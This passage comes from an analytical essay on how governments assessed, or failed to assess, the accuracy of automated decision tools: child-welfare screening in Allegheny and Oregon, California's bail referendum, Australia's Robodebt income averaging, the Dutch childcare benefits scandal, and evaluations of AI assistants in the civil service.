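None of this tested whether screeners made better decisions with the scores. The department began a pilot with 11 screeners in December 2018 and could have compared them with their colleagues, but it used the pilot mainly to plan training and procedures. During the roll-out it also merged its local hotlines into one and hired about 70 percent of the staff from outside child welfare. The *Safety at Screening Research Brief* acknowledges that the effect of any single change might be hard to identify.

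According to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022), Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff in May 2022 that it would drop the tool to reduce disparities in investigations. The department cited "extensive analysis" but would not describe the disparities. A spokesman said the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, which officials had long been considering. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in the recommendations of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), and after Oregon Senator Ron Wyden had questioned the department about bias.

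The department did not cite inaccuracy as a reason for its decision. It did not release its analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool widened the racial gaps that its designers had tried to narrow. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a commentary favourable to such tools, suggests that hostile press coverage may have influenced the decision. It cites evidence that the press ignored, including a study in which children with the highest AFST scores went to hospital with injuries about three times as often as those with low scores.

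### California's vote on bail

California's legislature passed a law in 2018 to abolish cash bail. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone home, most people accused of violent felonies would have stayed in jail, and judges would have decided the cases in between partly by using a risk assessment. Each county would have chosen its own tool (KQED, *Proposition 25 Would End Cash Bail*). The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020, 56 percent of voters rejected the law (EPIC, *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use*, 2020).

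Neither side cited a tool's accuracy in California's official voter guide, which includes the Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25*. Supporters argued that cash bail punished the poor, and stressed that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions. Opponents warned of "computer-based profiling", lost rights, higher costs and more crime. The guide lists a state branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and a county sheriff on the same side. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) objected both to racially biased tools and to the power the law would give judges to jail people.

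People who liked cash bail and people who distrusted algorithms both had reason to vote no, so the vote did not reflect opinions of risk scores alone. Courts in parts of California already used such tools and could continue to do so. Because counties could choose different tools, voters also had no single track record to examine.

| Place | Evidence about accuracy at the time | Objections about accuracy | Other objections |
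|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Eckerd's count of deaths in Florida; the state's own alerts | Impossible probabilities, missed deaths, bad data | No competitive bidding |
| Oregon | A test on past reports; an unpublished analysis | None from the department | Racial disparities, poor fit with a new procedure |
| California | None for the system as a whole | Biased predictions | Loss of bail, cost, judges' powers |

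Racial bias can belong in either of the last two columns, because a score that overstates the risk for one group is also inaccurate.

### Robodebt's averages

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, an automated debt-collection scheme that used income records to look for people the department had overpaid in welfare benefits. Its central calculation was unsound. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

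The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, but their benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. In an invented example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Ana and Ben each receive the full $500 for 13 of the year's 26 fortnights.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing | $1,000 every fortnight |
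| Annual income | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Correct benefit in the 13 fortnights | $500, because she had no work | $50 |
| True debt | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |
| Debt by averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives both people an income of $1,000 a fortnight, which is correct for Ben but not for Ana. Their cases can't be distinguished from annual income alone. Officials seem to have assumed that a debt found by averaging meant the person had failed to report income. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called this "extraordinary", in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia.

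Officials had warnings before the scheme began. In 2014 an assistant director, Tenille Collins, raised concerns that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. A colleague shared her concerns but felt pressed for time, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). That November, lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, the Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time.

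The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The errors could persist because the department learned of a mistake mainly when somebody proved it, which sometimes meant finding payslips from years earlier. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with a debt notice owe nothing, but only 15 of them challenge it and win, while everyone else pays. The department would count the 85 payments as successes and see an error rate of 15 percent. Checking a few hundred random cases against payslips before the launch would have revealed the true rate.

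In 2023 the Royal Commission called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of six people the Royal Commission had referred. In June the Federal Court approved a settlement requiring the government to pay a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

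### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to help choose which applications staff would check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff who received a high-scoring file did not learn why it had scored high.

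The model selected the families, but a legal rule caused much of the harm, and even a perfectly accurate model would have exposed families to it. The authority held that parents who made even a small mistake, such as leaving out a document, had to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

Officials had warnings in this case too. In 2017 an internal legal adviser concluded that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman criticised its conduct. The authority did not act on the advice at the time. The government resigned after a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020.

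Checking only the files that a model selects also makes the model look better than it is. If 30 percent of all applications contain a mistake, inspectors will find mistakes in about 30 percent of the selected files even if the model chooses at random.

### AI assistants in government offices

Governments have since adopted general AI assistants, which draft, summarise and answer questions. Anyone with the original document can check a summary the same day, so a track record would be much easier to build than in child protection. But the largest published trials mostly relied on users' own estimates of the time they had saved.

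In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In a later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions compared users with colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, though this also relied on self-reports.

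The Department for Business and Trade also looked at the work itself. Its evaluation, published in August 2025, found that Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. A survey of users would have missed the problem with Excel, though newer models may do better at it.

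Adoption has followed the favourable surveys more closely than the checks of output. Australia's 2024 trial of Copilot, with about 7,600 staff, relied largely on their own estimates. In November 2025 the government announced a plan to give every public servant access to generative AI. In the United States, OpenAI agreed in August 2025 to offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Its announcement cited a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees reported saving about 95 minutes on days when they used the tool. At that price, an agency risks little money by skipping a trial, but its staff still spend time checking answers or correcting errors they missed.
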